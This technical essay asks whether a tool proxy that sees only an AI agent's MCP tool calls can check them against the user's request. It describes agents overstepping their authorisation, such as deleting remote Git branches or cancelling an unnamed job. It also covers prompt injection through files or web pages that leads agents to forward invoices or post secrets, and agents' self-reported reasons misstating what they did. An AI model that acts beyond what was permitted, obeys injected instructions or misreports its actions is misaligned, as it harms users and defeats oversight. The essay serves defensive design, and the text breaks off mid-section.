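# Recording the user's request so that an AI agent's tool calls can be checked against it

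## What the agent, its tools and a proxy each see

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with access to tools, such as a file system, a mailbox or a payment service. After a user types a request, the model picks a tool, and the program runs it and returns the result. The model then picks the next step, and this repeats until it completes the task or stops without finishing. Each tool call is a structured message that names the tool and supplies its arguments. Organisations that want some control over their agents often place a program called a tool proxy between the agent and the tools, where it can log, change or block the calls. The proxy's log is good evidence of what the agent did but poor evidence of whether anyone asked for it, because the calls don't include the user's request.

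*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post by Anthropic about its coding agent, describes an incident from the company's internal log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". In Git, a version control program, a branch is a separate line of work that can exist as a local copy on one person's machine and as a remote copy on a shared server. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to select among them and issued a delete command, but the user may have meant only the local ones. If the command had passed through a proxy, the proxy's log would have shown a well-formed command but not the user's request.

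### The path of a request

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. When the project that maintains MCP released the current specification on 28 July 2026, it reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

The specification divides the work between hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application the user talks to, such as a chat program or a code editor. It runs the agent, holds the conversation and handles the user's consent. The host contains clients, each of which communicates with exactly one server. A server offers tools and may run on the user's machine or at another company. The language model is separate from all three, and the host calls it regardless of where it runs.

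Suppose that the Git tools in the branch case sit behind an MCP server, with a proxy in front of it. The request then takes this path:

1. The user types "clean up old branches" into the host.
2. The host passes those words to the model, along with descriptions of the tools on offer.
3. The model interprets the request and selects a tool, here one that lists branches. Its output is the tool's name and a set of arguments.
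4. The client for the Git server puts these into an MCP message and sends it off.
5. The proxy receives the message, logs it, applies whatever rules it has, and forwards the message or refuses it.
6. The server runs the tool and returns the result, a list of branches, by the same route.
7. The host gives the result to the model, which either selects another tool (here the deletion) or writes a reply for the user.

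*We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the same sequence for MCP in general, but without the proxy. Steps 3 to 7 repeat for every call. The user's words appear only in steps 1 and 2.

The Internet-Draft *Agent-Tool Proxy Modes* (2026), a working document for a possible internet standard, treats "proxy", "gateway" and "sidecar" as synonyms for any component on the path between a client and one or more servers. Companies install gateways largely to simplify administration. *GATEWAYBENCH* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of seven widely deployed products, explains that when there are many agents and many servers, each agent would otherwise have to keep track of addresses, credentials and changes to the tools. A gateway gives the agents one address for everything and, as a side effect, gives the organisation one place from which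 to watch the calls.

A proxy can record only what passes through it. A coding agent can run Git directly, as a command on the user's machine. If it deletes something that way, a proxy on the MCP connection will have no record of the deletion.

### Who sees what

The table shows what reaches each party when an application follows the specification and adds nothing of its own.

| Party | User's words | Agent's reasoning | Tool arguments | Tool results | Calls to other servers |
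|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Yes | As far as the model returns it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model | Yes | Yes | Yes, it writes them | Yes, once the host passes them on | Yes |
| MCP client | Not in the messages it carries | No | For its one server | For its one server | No |
| Tool proxy | No | No | Yes | Yes | Only to servers behind the same proxy |
| MCP server | No | No | For its own tools | For its own tools | No |

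The client's row depends on the host's design, because a client is code inside the host and only that design separates it from the conversation. A proxy or server usually runs as a separate program and sees only the messages that reach it.

Proxies and servers can also receive some of the user's words, despite the "No" under "User's words", because the model often copies pieces of the request into the arguments, such as a city into a weather query or a name into an address field. Some gateways get slightly more. Zheng and colleagues distinguish gateways that list every tool for the agent from gateways that make the agent look for the tools it needs, in some products by searching. A gateway with a search function receives the agent's description of what it is looking for, which hints at the task. However, the agent writes that description, so it will search for the wrong thing if it has misread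 the request.

The host is therefore the only component outside the model that has both the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic's checker for Claude Code reads the two together, which a proxy on the MCP connection cannot do.

### Inside one tool call

Here is the deletion as an MCP message, in the format given in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026). The tool and the branch are made up.

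```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "delete_remote_branch",
    "arguments": {
      "remote": "origin",
      "branch": "feature/login-page"
    },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "my-app",
        "version": "1.0"
      },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
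    }
  }
}
```

The `id` lets the client match the reply to the call, and `method` marks the message as a tool call. The tool's name and arguments follow ("origin" is Git's usual name for the shared server). `_meta` holds data about the message itself. The message has no field for the user's request.

The core specification of the Model Context Protocol reserves no metadata key for the user's request. Its *Overview* (2026) lists all the keys that the specification does reserve in `_meta`: a progress token, the protocol version, the name and version of the client software, the client's capabilities, a log level, a subscription identifier, and three keys for tracing a call across systems. Vendors may define further keys under their own prefix, so a host could attach the user's words there if its developers chose to. However, a proxy cannot count on hosts doing this, and it would have to trust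 the host about the contents. Even the name of the client software is self-reported by the sender, and the maintainers advise against basing security decisions on it.

Under the protocol's July 2026 revision, HTTP message headers also carry the method and the tool's name, so a gateway can route or refuse a call without reading the body. This helps a proxy enforce a rule such as "no deletions". But the revision also removed the session identifier and made every message self-contained. Clients may now mix calls from unrelated conversations on one connection, and a server must not assume that calls on the same connection belong together. If a proxy logs a listing of branches and then a deletion, the connection doesn't show whether both came from the same user's task.

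### Why the conversation stays with the host

The missing field follows from a design principle in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. They receive only the context they need, and the full history stays with the host. The principle was already in the protocol's first specification, published in November 2024.

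The maintainers describe the rule in terms of isolation and security boundaries. They also wanted servers to be very easy to build, which is simpler if a server has one narrow job and doesn't have to manage a conversation. The rule also protects privacy, because many servers belong to companies the user knows nothing about. *IntentMiner* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models such a server as "semi-honest", meaning that it runs every call faithfully but its operator may still try to learn about the user from the data it receives. In the paper's example, an agent calls a tool that recommends heart-healthy food, and the arguments include high blood pressure, borderline cholesterol and prediabetes. The tool needs some of that information, but it doesn't need the rest of the conversation, where the user may have mentioned a doctor, an employer or a family quarrel.

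So the rule limits what a server's operator learns, but the operator can often still work out what the user wanted. Yao and colleagues gave language models only the tool descriptions, calls and results from a set of simulated conversations and had them infer the user's intent. Other models, acting as judges, rated the inferred intent as matching the original query in about 73 to 86 per cent of cases, depending on which model did the inferring. The judges compared the aims and did not assess what the user had permitted.

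A tool proxy receives what the servers behind it receive, so under the rule it doesn't see the user's request either. The reasoning behind the rule applies less well to a proxy. The maintainers wrote it about servers, and the proxy is not one of the architecture's core components. If an employer runs both the host and the proxy, the proxy is not really the curious outsider that Yao and colleagues have in mind. Giving it the request still has a drawback, because another system, with its own logs and administrators, would then hold the user's words. A proxy run by a third party raises the same worry as a server, or a worse one, since it handles the calls to every server behind it.

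The principle is a recommendation (a "should"), and the message format allows a host to send the user's request along. A developer who wants tool calls checked against requests can choose to do this. Under the specification's default, however, a proxy doesn't receive the request.

### Request, intent and authorisation

Even a proxy that had the user's words would not thereby know what the user wanted, or what the user had allowed.

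The user request is the words and any attachments that start the agent's work or later redirect it. In the branch case, it is "clean up old branches", which a program could store exactly. User intent is what the person wants, perhaps a shorter list of branches on their own laptop in this case. No program can store intent, but the request is evidence of it. That evidence is rather weak here because the request doesn't specify how old a branch must be or whose copies to clean up.

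Authorisation covers only what the user has permitted the agent to do, which is narrower than everything that would serve the user's goal. Deleting remote branches would serve the goal of having fewer old branches, but that doesn't mean the user permitted it. Anthropic instructs its checker to assess whether the user authorised the action, not just whether it relates to the user's goal. Anything the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Under this policy, "clean up my branches" does not cover a batch deletion, and "can we fix this?" is a question rather than an order. The policy is deliberately cautious, and some users who want their remote branches deleted will find it tiresome to have to say so explicitly.

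In another case from the same log, a user told the agent "cancel my job". The agent looked through the jobs on a computing cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. There is little doubt about what the user wanted, and the request authorised the agent to cancel one particular job, but it didn't identify that job. The agent chose the target itself, and the job it chose could have been someone else's.

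MCP's documents use "authorisation" in another sense, to mean whether a client's credentials let it connect to a server and which tools its access token lets it use. An agent can hold a token that lets it delete remote branches even though its user hasn't permitted that. Proxies routinely check tokens, but to check the user's permission, a proxy would need the request or some other record of what the user agreed to.

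### Why an action departs from what the user wanted

Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action:

- Overeager behaviour: the agent has the user's goal right but takes a step beyond what the user would approve, such as using a credential it happened to find.
- Honest mistake: the agent misjudges how far an action reaches, for instance by taking a shared resource for a test copy.
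- Prompt injection: instructions hidden in material the agent reads, such as a file, a web page or a tool's output, turn it from the user's task to someone else's.
- Misaligned model: the agent pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in the post that it did not currently see this in practice, though it evaluates every model it releases for it.

The list comes from one company's work on its own product, and the boundaries between its categories are not sharp. Anthropic classes the branch deletion as overeager but also attributes it to a misinterpreted instruction, which sounds like an honest mistake, so it was probably some of each.

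The message above would look the same whichever of these causes produced it, or if the user had asked for exactly that deletion. Adding the user's request would help with some causes more than others. If the user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" and an injected instruction makes it post a password file to an unknown address, even a crude comparison should reveal the mismatch. Overeager behaviour is harder to catch, as Anthropic found, because the action looks like sensible problem-solving and does serve the user's goal. With an honest mistake, the call may match the request perfectly. For example, a user asks the agent to delete the test database, and the agent calls the deletion tool on a database it wrongly believes is the test one. The error is about a fact that appears in neither the request nor the call.

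## Why tool calls alone do not show what the user asked for

A proxy that never receives the user's request can't replace a record of it by guessing from the tool calls, because the guess inherits any mistake the agent has made. Language models are good at inferring a plausible request from clues such as a branch name or a delivery address. But the agent chose those details based on its own reading of the request, and the check is meant to test whether that reading was correct.

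### One call, several requests

Suppose a proxy logs the deletion of the branch `feature/login-page` from the shared server. Any of these requests could have come before it:

- "Delete the login-page branch everywhere", which authorises the deletion.
- "Remove all branches on the server that nobody has touched since March", which authorises it if the branch is old enough.
- "Clean up old branches", which leaves the matter open.
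- "Tidy up the branches on my laptop, but leave the server alone", which forbids it.

The proxy receives the same message each time, so any rule it applies to that message either allows the deletion every time, even for the user who wanted the server left alone, or blocks it every time, even for the user who named the branch.

Xiao (2026) proves a general version of this in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*. If two situations look identical to a guardrail (a program that screens what an agent does or writes), but the action is authorised in only one of them, a guardrail that always gives the same answer to the same input must be wrong in one. Randomising the answer doesn't help, because a guardrail that answers "authorised" with probability p is right with probability p in one situation and 1 − p in the other, which averages to one half whatever p is.

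To illustrate the proof, Xiao built 64 pairs of made-up tasks in which an agent passes on a summary of someone's contact details. Within each pair, the task, contact details and proposed reply were byte-for-byte identical, and only an outside policy that allowed or denied the disclosure differed. A baseline without the policy got 64 of the 128 decisions right, while consulting the policy got all 128 right. Since Xiao constructed the pairs to have this property, the figures don't measure how often such pairs occur in real work. A tool proxy doesn't have even the text of the task, which Xiao's guardrail had, so more situations will look identical to it.

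The user study *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) suggests that a rule about kinds of action, such as letting agents read but not delete, would work badly for the proxy on an ordinary day. Participants supervised an agent through 18 scripted actions involving email, a calendar and a trip to the airport. The day's goals required 11 of the actions, and the other 7 went beyond them, such as phoning the airport when nobody had asked for a call. Spending money, sending information and deleting things each appeared among both the required and the excessive actions. Only access to private data was always excessive. The researchers set these proportions when they wrote the script, but the actions are mundane enough that a real day would probably mix them similarly.

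### Why guessing the request first does not help

A check is a function, C(request, calls), that returns "allow" or "block". A proxy without the request might use a language model, G, to guess it from the calls and then run the same check on the guess:

C(G(calls), calls)

Because the calls are now the only input, the whole arrangement is a function D(calls), which is a fixed policy on call sequences. Two sessions with the same calls get the same verdict, whatever their users typed. Writing out a plausible request along the way may make D easier to build or to explain to an auditor, but it cannot separate those two sessions.

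A proxy often has information beyond the calls, such as who the user is, what time it is and what people in that department usually do. This improves the guess about what the user asked for on average, since a release manager deletes branches from a server more often than a new trainee does. But the information only shows what such users tend to ask for, so a release manager who said "leave the server alone" this morning gets the same verdict as on any other day.

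Inferring the request from the calls also biases the check towards approval. G infers the request that best explains the calls, and the best explanation for a deleted remote branch is usually that someone asked for its deletion. When the proxy then compares the deletion with this inferred request, the two match. A mismatch can arise only if a call differs so much from the others that G infers a request that doesn't account for it.

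*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes expressed intent, the request as the user stated it, from inferred intent, a classifier's interpretation of that request. Both start from the user's words. In that design, intent may narrow the permissions that fixed rules grant but may never widen them, so a bad interpretation can cause a needless refusal but can't allow anything those rules forbid. A proxy that guesses the user's intent from tool calls could follow the same restriction. Its guess would then be one more blocking rule, with the same limits as any other that depends only on the calls.

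### The branch deletion in numbers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much the proxy can learn from a deletion. The numbers here are invented. Suppose that 20 per cent of clean-up requests cover remote branches and 80 per cent cover local branches only. If the request covers remote branches, the agent deletes some of them with probability 0.9. If it covers only local ones, the agent misreads it or gets carried away, and deletes remote branches anyway, with probability 0.05. Among 1,000 requests, this gives:

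| | Request covers remote branches | Request covers local branches only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes remote branches | 180 | 40 | 220 |
| Agent does not | 20 | 760 | 780 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Once the proxy has seen a remote deletion, the probability that the request covered it is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.18 / 0.22 ≈ 0.82

The deletion call is good evidence, since it raises the probability that the user wanted the deletion from 0.2 to 0.82. But 40 of the 220 deletions are still unauthorised, and the proxy can't distinguish them from the rest. It can either allow all 220 or block them all, including the 180 that users wanted. Blocking is better if an unauthorised deletion does more than 4.5 times the harm of a needless block (180 divided by 40). This is a sensible way to set a policy, but the policy applies the same decision to every user, whether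 or not they asked for the deletion.

More calls from the same session may not help much. The proxy starts with odds of 1 to 4 that the request covered remote branches. The deletion is 18 times as likely if the request covered them (0.9 against 0.05), which brings the odds to 4.5 to 1. Reaching 99 per cent confidence would require further evidence that is about 22 times as likely in authorised sessions as in unauthorised ones. However, an agent that has misread the request lists the remote branches, filters them by age and deletes them one by one, just as it would if the user had asked for that. Each of these steps is about equally likely in both kinds of session and barely changes the odds.

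The result also depends on how often agents overstep, which varies a lot. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents harmless tasks in which a careless agent could easily do too much, and counted the runs in which it did. Over about 7,500 runs, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI went out of scope 5.4 to 27.7 per cent of the time, depending on the product and the underlying model. OpenHands, which asks before it continues, went out of scope 0.2 to 4.5 per cent of the time.

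The wording of the request also mattered. Qu and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they explicitly stated what the user consented to. Claude Code took out-of-scope actions in none of the runs with the statement and in 17.1 per cent of the runs without it. These rates cover out-of-scope actions of any kind, in scenarios designed to elicit them, so they don't transfer directly to branch deletions. But if we use them in the example in place of 0.05, the probability that a remote deletion was authorised is 1 when the request includes the statement and about 0.57 when it doesn't. The proxy would need to read the request to determine which figure applies.

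### When an attacker picks the call

The branch example assumes that the agent is trying to serve the user, but under prompt injection, someone else may have chosen the call. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) counts an injection as successful when untrusted tool output causes a call that the user's request does not authorize.

Suppose a web page contains a hidden instruction to forward the latest invoice to an outside address, and the agent obeys. It would have done so whether the user had asked for a flight, a summary or a clean-up of branches. Because the call is equally likely under each of these requests, by Bayes' rule it does not change the proxy's probabilities. A model that assumes the calls serve the user will still make a guess, perhaps that the user wanted to send the invoice to an accountant. An attacker who expects such a model can make that guess more convincing by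 having the agent look up the accountant's name first.

The proxy could instead distrust every argument whose value came from a tool's output. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* rejects this remedy because legitimate actions often depend on information that the agent can only find while it works. If a user asks the agent to pay the plumber's invoice, the amount and the account number come from an email. A fraudulent invoice would arrive in the same mailbox and lead to a payment call of the same form, but the user did not ask for that payment.

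### What a proxy can check without the request

A fixed policy works well where hardly any user would ask for the action. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the user asks the agent to send a password file to an unknown address in one session in 1,000, that the agent complies nine times in ten, and that injection or error produces the same call in 1 per cent of all other sessions. By Bayes' rule, about 92 per cent of these calls are unauthorised. A proxy can then reasonably block them without reading the request, although it will sometimes block a call that the user asked for.

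Qu and colleagues define an action as overeager if it goes beyond what the prompt explicitly or implicitly authorises and either changes something or reads from a sensitive location. A log of tool calls can often show the changes and sensitive reads, but it can't show what the prompt authorises.

Three kinds of check need only the calls.

The proxy can look for secrets in a tool call's arguments because access keys and private keys often have recognisable formats, and an organisation can supply a list of its own. In Anthropic's example, an agent reads a file with an instruction to post the contents of `.env`, which commonly holds passwords, to a web address. Anthropic's checker does not receive the file with the instruction, but it can still block the post because no ordinary task calls for it. Some tasks require the agent to handle credentials, and Anthropic's default rules make an exception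 for standard ways of logging in.

An administrator can ban a tool, cap the size of a payment or limit the number of deletions in an hour. Other rules list tools that are always allowed. Claude Code, for example, lets the agent read files and search text without consulting its classifier, since those tools can't change anything. These rules set what the organisation permits, but the user may have permitted less. For example, an agent may be allowed to spend up to £500 when the employee using it hasn't asked it to buy anything.

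**A sudden change of direction.** If an agent reads and edits source files for an hour and then orders a bank transfer, the change is visible in its tool calls. It may well be a sign of prompt injection, but the user may also have typed a new instruction, which the proxy doesn't receive. A check for such changes also tends to miss overeager actions, because they follow naturally from earlier steps, as when an agent lists old branches and then deletes them. The proxy must also know which calls belong to the same task, and since MCP's July 2026 revision it can't tell this from the connection.

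Anthropic's default list for Claude Code has more than twenty blocking rules. The table shows whether a proxy could apply five of them, assuming that the relevant calls pass through the proxy.

| Action that the rule blocks | What a proxy needs in order to apply it |
|---|---|
| Overwriting a project's history with a forced push | The command |
| Disabling logging | The command |
| Searching credential stores for usable tokens | The call, and a list of where credentials are kept |
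| Changing shared jobs that the agent did not create | A record of the jobs the agent did create |
| Sending data to a service the user never specified | The user's words |

A proxy could enforce most of these rules without knowing what the user asked for, and this would prevent some serious accidents. But it would have no good rule for deleting remote branches. Deleting an old branch from a server is routine maintenance, so a ban would block many people's ordinary work, and without a ban the proxy would let unauthorised deletions through.

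### A classifier that saw only tool calls

While building its classifier for Claude Code, Anthropic tested a variant that received only the tool calls, without the user's messages. This variant had the lowest rate of false negatives (dangerous actions let through), but Anthropic rejected it because it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

The result is consistent with the branch example. A classifier that can't separate the 40 unauthorised deletions from the 180 authorised ones can still catch all 40 by blocking all 220. A low rate of missed dangers therefore doesn't show that the classifier identified what users wanted. However, the evidence is thin because Anthropic was testing its own product, it describes the comparison in one sentence without figures, and its set of real overeager actions contained only 52 cases.

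Xiao's main experiment measured a similar failure in a different setting, using email agents and a guardrail called DonkeyRail. To catch malicious instructions that copy themselves from one message to the next, DonkeyRail flags a reply if its text closely resembles the records that the agent retrieved. It takes no account of what the user asked for. Xiao gave it legitimate replies from two language models, including replies to users who had explicitly asked the agent to quote a record or reuse a template. It flagged 70 of 192 replies from one model and 98 of 192 from the other, including every reply that reproduced the quotation or template in full as the user had requested. It never flagged ordinary acknowledgements of a meeting.

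DonkeyRail also missed 8 of the 19 replies that passed a planted instruction on to later agents, so it was not simply too strict. It is a crude tool that measures overlap in wording, and a language model reading tool calls would do better in many ways. But the false alarms on quotations have a more basic cause, which is that copying was wrong in some tasks and right in others, and the two could be distinguished only by the user's request.

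### Studies that do recover what users wanted

Several research groups have inferred users' requests from an agent's behaviour with considerable success. They present this as a threat to privacy, but it is also the best evidence that a proxy might be able to check tool calls without a record of the user's request.

The study by Yao and colleagues comes closest to a proxy's position, because their system, IntentMiner, uses only what an MCP server receives. For each call, a language model infers the tool's purpose from its name and description, refines this with the arguments, and checks it against the result. The model then combines these guesses into one statement of what the user intended. The data came from ToolACE, a public dataset of 11,300 dialogues in which software simulates the user, the agent and the tools. Of these, 1,043 involve tool calls.

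The model judges gave the six inferring models match rates from about 73 per cent (Qwen3) to about 86 per cent (Gemini 2.5). IntentMiner also recovered 75 to 84 per cent of the named entities in the queries, such as places and products. Much of that came from the tool calls' arguments. Without them, for example, the system inferred only "a specific country" when a user had asked about Brazil. A tool proxy has access to the same information, so it could probably do about as well on similar dialogues.

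Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025), in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, worked with much less information. Their observer, such as an internet provider, could see which sites an agent contacted and when, but not the contents. A research agent typically visits dozens of sites for one question, and the list is revealing. The team gave a language model five example prompts with the traffic they had caused, then had it reconstruct new prompts from traffic alone.

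They report recovering over 73 per cent of the "functional and domain knowledge" of prompts. This figure is based on average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for 20 test prompts from one collection of search tasks. Reconstructions scored 0.77 for having the same kind of goal as the original, 0.735 for using the same kind of source, and 0.52 for agreeing on the actual subject. On another collection, the first two scores fell to about 0.6 and the last to 0.43. These results are impressive for someone who can't read any of the pages, but the reconstructions are still far from the user's words.

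In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) obtained finer detail about the user's request by interfering with what the agent reads. Their attacker places a link on a web page that the agent is likely to read. The link leads to a site that offers several references on different topics, and once the agent picks the one that suits its task, the site offers a narrower choice. In the paper's example, the user has asked why influenza can be deadlier than COVID-19 for children. The agent chooses "Biological Mechanisms" over "Clinical Outcomes", then "Immune Response" over "Pathogenesis", and the attacker learns more about the question from each choice.

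The team tested this with four agents and three language models on 500 questions from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The attack needed six or seven such choices per question on average. When the agent had acted on the planted choices, the attack recovered the main concepts of the question with an F1 score of 0.89. F1 combines the share of recovered concepts that are correct with the share of correct concepts that were recovered, and a perfect score is 1. The attack was less good at identifying what the user wanted done with these concepts. It chose the right one of six categories, such as "explain", "compare" or "recommend", for 70 per cent of the questions. An ordinary proxy only watches and doesn't plant choices, so it should recover less than this attack did.

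### What the recovered requests leave out

A checker can't assume that the agent is trustworthy and strictly follows the user's instructions, because it exists to find the cases where the agent did not follow them. Yao and colleagues make this assumption, which is reasonable for a study of curious servers. Liang and colleagues tested how much an attack depends on the agent's choices by replacing them with random ones and leaving the rest of the attack unchanged. For one of the agents, the score on StackExchange questions fell from 0.81 to 0.10. An agent that follows an attacker's instructions doesn't choose at random, but its choices may have just as little to do with the user's question.

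A program can also guess requests accurately and still fail completely at checking. In the branch example, a program that answers "the user wanted remote branches deleted" after every remote deletion is right in 180 of 220 cases, or 82 per cent. That accuracy is within the range that Yao and colleagues report, though the numbers in the example are invented. The program detects none of the 40 unauthorised deletions, which are the cases a checker is supposed to find.

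This difficulty predates language-model agents. Goal recognition is the general task of working out what someone is trying to achieve from what they do. Inverse reinforcement learning is a mathematical form of this task. It represents the goal as a reward function, which assigns a score to each outcome, and looks for a function that the observed behaviour would maximise. More than one function always fits, because doubling every score leaves the best behaviour unchanged and scoring every outcome zero makes any behaviour optimal. Even more functions fit if the actor may have made mistakes. For example, an agent may have carried out a remote deletion because the user wanted it, or because the agent misunderstood a user who didn't.

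Researchers usually infer a goal from actions by assuming that the actor succeeded and choosing the most likely goal. *Identifying User Goals from UI Trajectories* (2024), which infers what people wanted from their clicks and screens, does both. It acknowledges that one sequence of steps may fulfil several intents, often because some users state their wishes more specifically than others, but it expects the model to predict the most likely one. For a checker, the less likely intents matter too, because a request with an unusual limit would be among them.

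None of the three privacy studies measures whether the inferred request contains the user's limits, exclusions or consent. In one pair that Yao and colleagues offer as a close match, the user asked for upcoming events about Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, starting with the first page of results. The inferred intent was to retrieve a list of future Azure events, with no mention of the first page. The omission is harmless here, but it would not be in a request to delete files "but start with the first folder".

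Jeong and colleagues score reconstructions on the user's goal, the type of source and the topic. By their standard, "How do work visas differ across southern Europe?" is a successful reconstruction of a request to compare the digital nomad visas of Italy and Spain. An eavesdropper would learn from it what the user was interested in, but if the task had been to apply for a visa, a checker working from the reconstruction would have no reason to object to an application in Portugal. Liang and colleagues score concepts and categories of question. Their test questions also ask only for information, so a user would have had little to forbid.

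Limits set by the user are hard to recover from tool calls, whether or not the agent obeys them. If a user says "don't touch the release branch" and the agent complies, the log contains no call that touches that branch. The log would look the same if the user had never mentioned the branch and the agent had no reason to touch it. If the agent ignores the instruction and deletes the branch, the log shows the deletion, and a model built on the assumption that the agent was faithful will treat it as something the user wanted.

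Consent given during the work is also missing from the tool calls, because the user gives it in the conversation with the host. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) instructs the judge deciding whether an agent did too much not to penalise an expansion of the task that the user has approved along the way with words such as "yes, go ahead". A judge with only the tool calls couldn't follow that instruction, because the calls look the same with and without the approval.

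Other researchers took the limits from the user's messages. *Terminal-Universe* (2026), a project that turns records of agents' work into practice environments, includes a prompt for recovering the user's intent from such a record. The prompt instructs a model to identify the main objective, up to three things the agent must do, and up to three it must not do. The model is to start from the user's first substantive message and use later turns only for clarifications and added constraints. It is also not to replace vague language with specific values inferred from the agent's actions. Under that rule, "clean up old branches" would stay as vague as the user made it, whereas a guess from the tool calls would turn it into a request to delete branches from the server.

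## Asking the agent or the user at the proxy

If a proxy can't work out the user's request from the tool calls, it can ask the agent or the user, without any change to the host. To ask the agent, the proxy adds a field to every tool in which the agent explains why it is making the call. This doesn't interrupt the user, but the proxy gets the agent's explanation rather than the user's own answer. To ask the user directly, the proxy can send a question through an MCP feature called elicitation, which the user has to stop and answer.

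### Adding a field to every tool

Each MCP tool comes with a schema, which lists the arguments the tool takes. The made-up tool for deleting branches might have this one:

```json
{
  "name": "delete_remote_branch",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "remote": { "type": "string" },
      "branch": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["remote", "branch"]
  }
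}
```

The proxy changes it to this:

```json
{
  "name": "delete_remote_branch",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "remote": { "type": "string" },
      "branch": { "type": "string" },
      "context": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "In 15 to 25 words, explain why you are calling this tool and what the user wants."
      }
    },
    "required": ["remote", "branch", "context"]
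  }
}
```

The field then collects its text as follows:

1. The host asks for the list of tools, and the server returns it.
2. The proxy adds `context` to each schema before the list reaches the host.
3. The host passes the schemas to the model. Agent frameworks copy the descriptions of arguments into the model's input word for word, as *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) explains, so the model reads the new description as an instruction.
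4. The model calls the tool and fills in `context` along with the real arguments.
5. The proxy logs the text, removes it and forwards the rest of the call.
6. The tool runs with the arguments it has always had.

An agent that interprets "clean up old branches" as including branches on the shared server might write: "Deleting an old feature branch from the shared server because the user asked me to clean up old branches."

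Several companies offer this as analytics for developers of MCP servers. Their software runs inside the server but rewrites the schemas as a proxy would. MCPcat adds a required `context` field and by default asks for 15 to 25 words in the third person. The default prompt in PostHog's *Capturing agent intent* asks for the same length and form, and also asks how the call supports the user's goal. Alpic calls its field `user_intent` and tells the model to leave out personal data. HyprMCP, a gateway, asks for the user's prompt and the conversation history.

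MCPcat's documentation calls the stored text "user intent" on one page and "agent intent" on another. "Agent intent" is more accurate because the agent writes the text.

MCPProxy's *Intent Declaration* describes a proxy that also makes the agent classify each call. The agent must choose between three versions of the calling tool, for reading, writing and destructive operations, and may add a reason of up to 1,000 characters. A user can then let a code editor approve reads automatically and ask before anything destructive. MCPProxy compares the agent's choice with the server's labels for its tools, and rejects a call that the agent classifies as a read if the server has labelled the tool destructive. If the server provides no label, MCPProxy accepts the agent's choice. The proxy has nothing to check the written reason against, so it would log "User confirmed deletion of test repository", an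 example from its documentation, whether or not the user had confirmed anything.

### What the agent's explanation is worth

The text in such a field is an agent-stated goal. It can give the proxy more information than a goal guessed from the calls, because the agent has read the user's words. The agent may therefore explain the same call differently for two users with different requests.

However, the agent is also what the proxy is trying to check. In the branch deletion above, the agent explained itself sincerely and even reported the request fairly. A checker that compared the explanation with the call would find a match, because both follow from the same misreading. If the user had added "but leave the server alone" and the agent had overlooked it, the agent would probably have left it out of the explanation too.

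Prompt injection makes this worse, because hidden instructions that tell the agent which call to make can also tell it what to write in the field. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* avoids the problem by taking the request only from trusted conversation input, which excludes any field the agent writes. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) treats all arguments of a call as untrusted because the agent may have copied an attacker's text into them. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) does the same, and its threat model includes text made to look like a statement of intent. Anthropic keeps the agent's own explanations from its checker for a similar reason.

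Even when the agent is honest, its explanation may omit details the checker needs. An explanation of twenty-five words has little room for limits and exceptions. PostHog's default prompt also instructs the agent to refer to people by roles such as "a user" or "the customer", which is sensible for analytics. But if the user asked the agent to send an invoice to a particular customer, the checker needs to know which one.

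The agent may also leave the field empty. PostHog still lets the call through, even if the schema marks the field as required. It can then run a function supplied by the server's developer that writes a substitute, such as "Searching events for" followed by the search term. PostHog labels the substitute "inferred" so that an analyst can distinguish it from what the agent wrote. A substitute like this comes entirely from the call, so it gives a checker no new information.

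None of this matters much to a developer who uses these products to learn what people do with a server, because some wrong explanations among thousands are tolerable. Alpic, for example, sorts the explanations into categories and shows which are becoming more common. The field also helps with debugging, because a developer who has the conversation can use a misstated request to find where the agent went wrong. A checker, however, has to decide about one call at a time, and it needs the explanation to be right in the cases where the agent is wrong.

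### Measurements of how honest agents are

No one seems to have published a measurement of how often the text in an injected field matches what the user asked for. MCPcat, PostHog and Alpic give no accuracy figures in their documentation of the field. The nearest evidence is in *EPISTEME*, where Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents admit to cheating when they have to give a reason for each call.

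The team changed the program that runs the agent so that every shell command needed a reason and a type. The agent chose from seven types, three of which were for read-only commands. Tools for reading and editing files needed only a reason. The program rejected any reason shorter than 20 characters. After each call, it compared the files with their earlier state. If a file changed during a command that the agent had declared read-only, the program recorded a contradiction.

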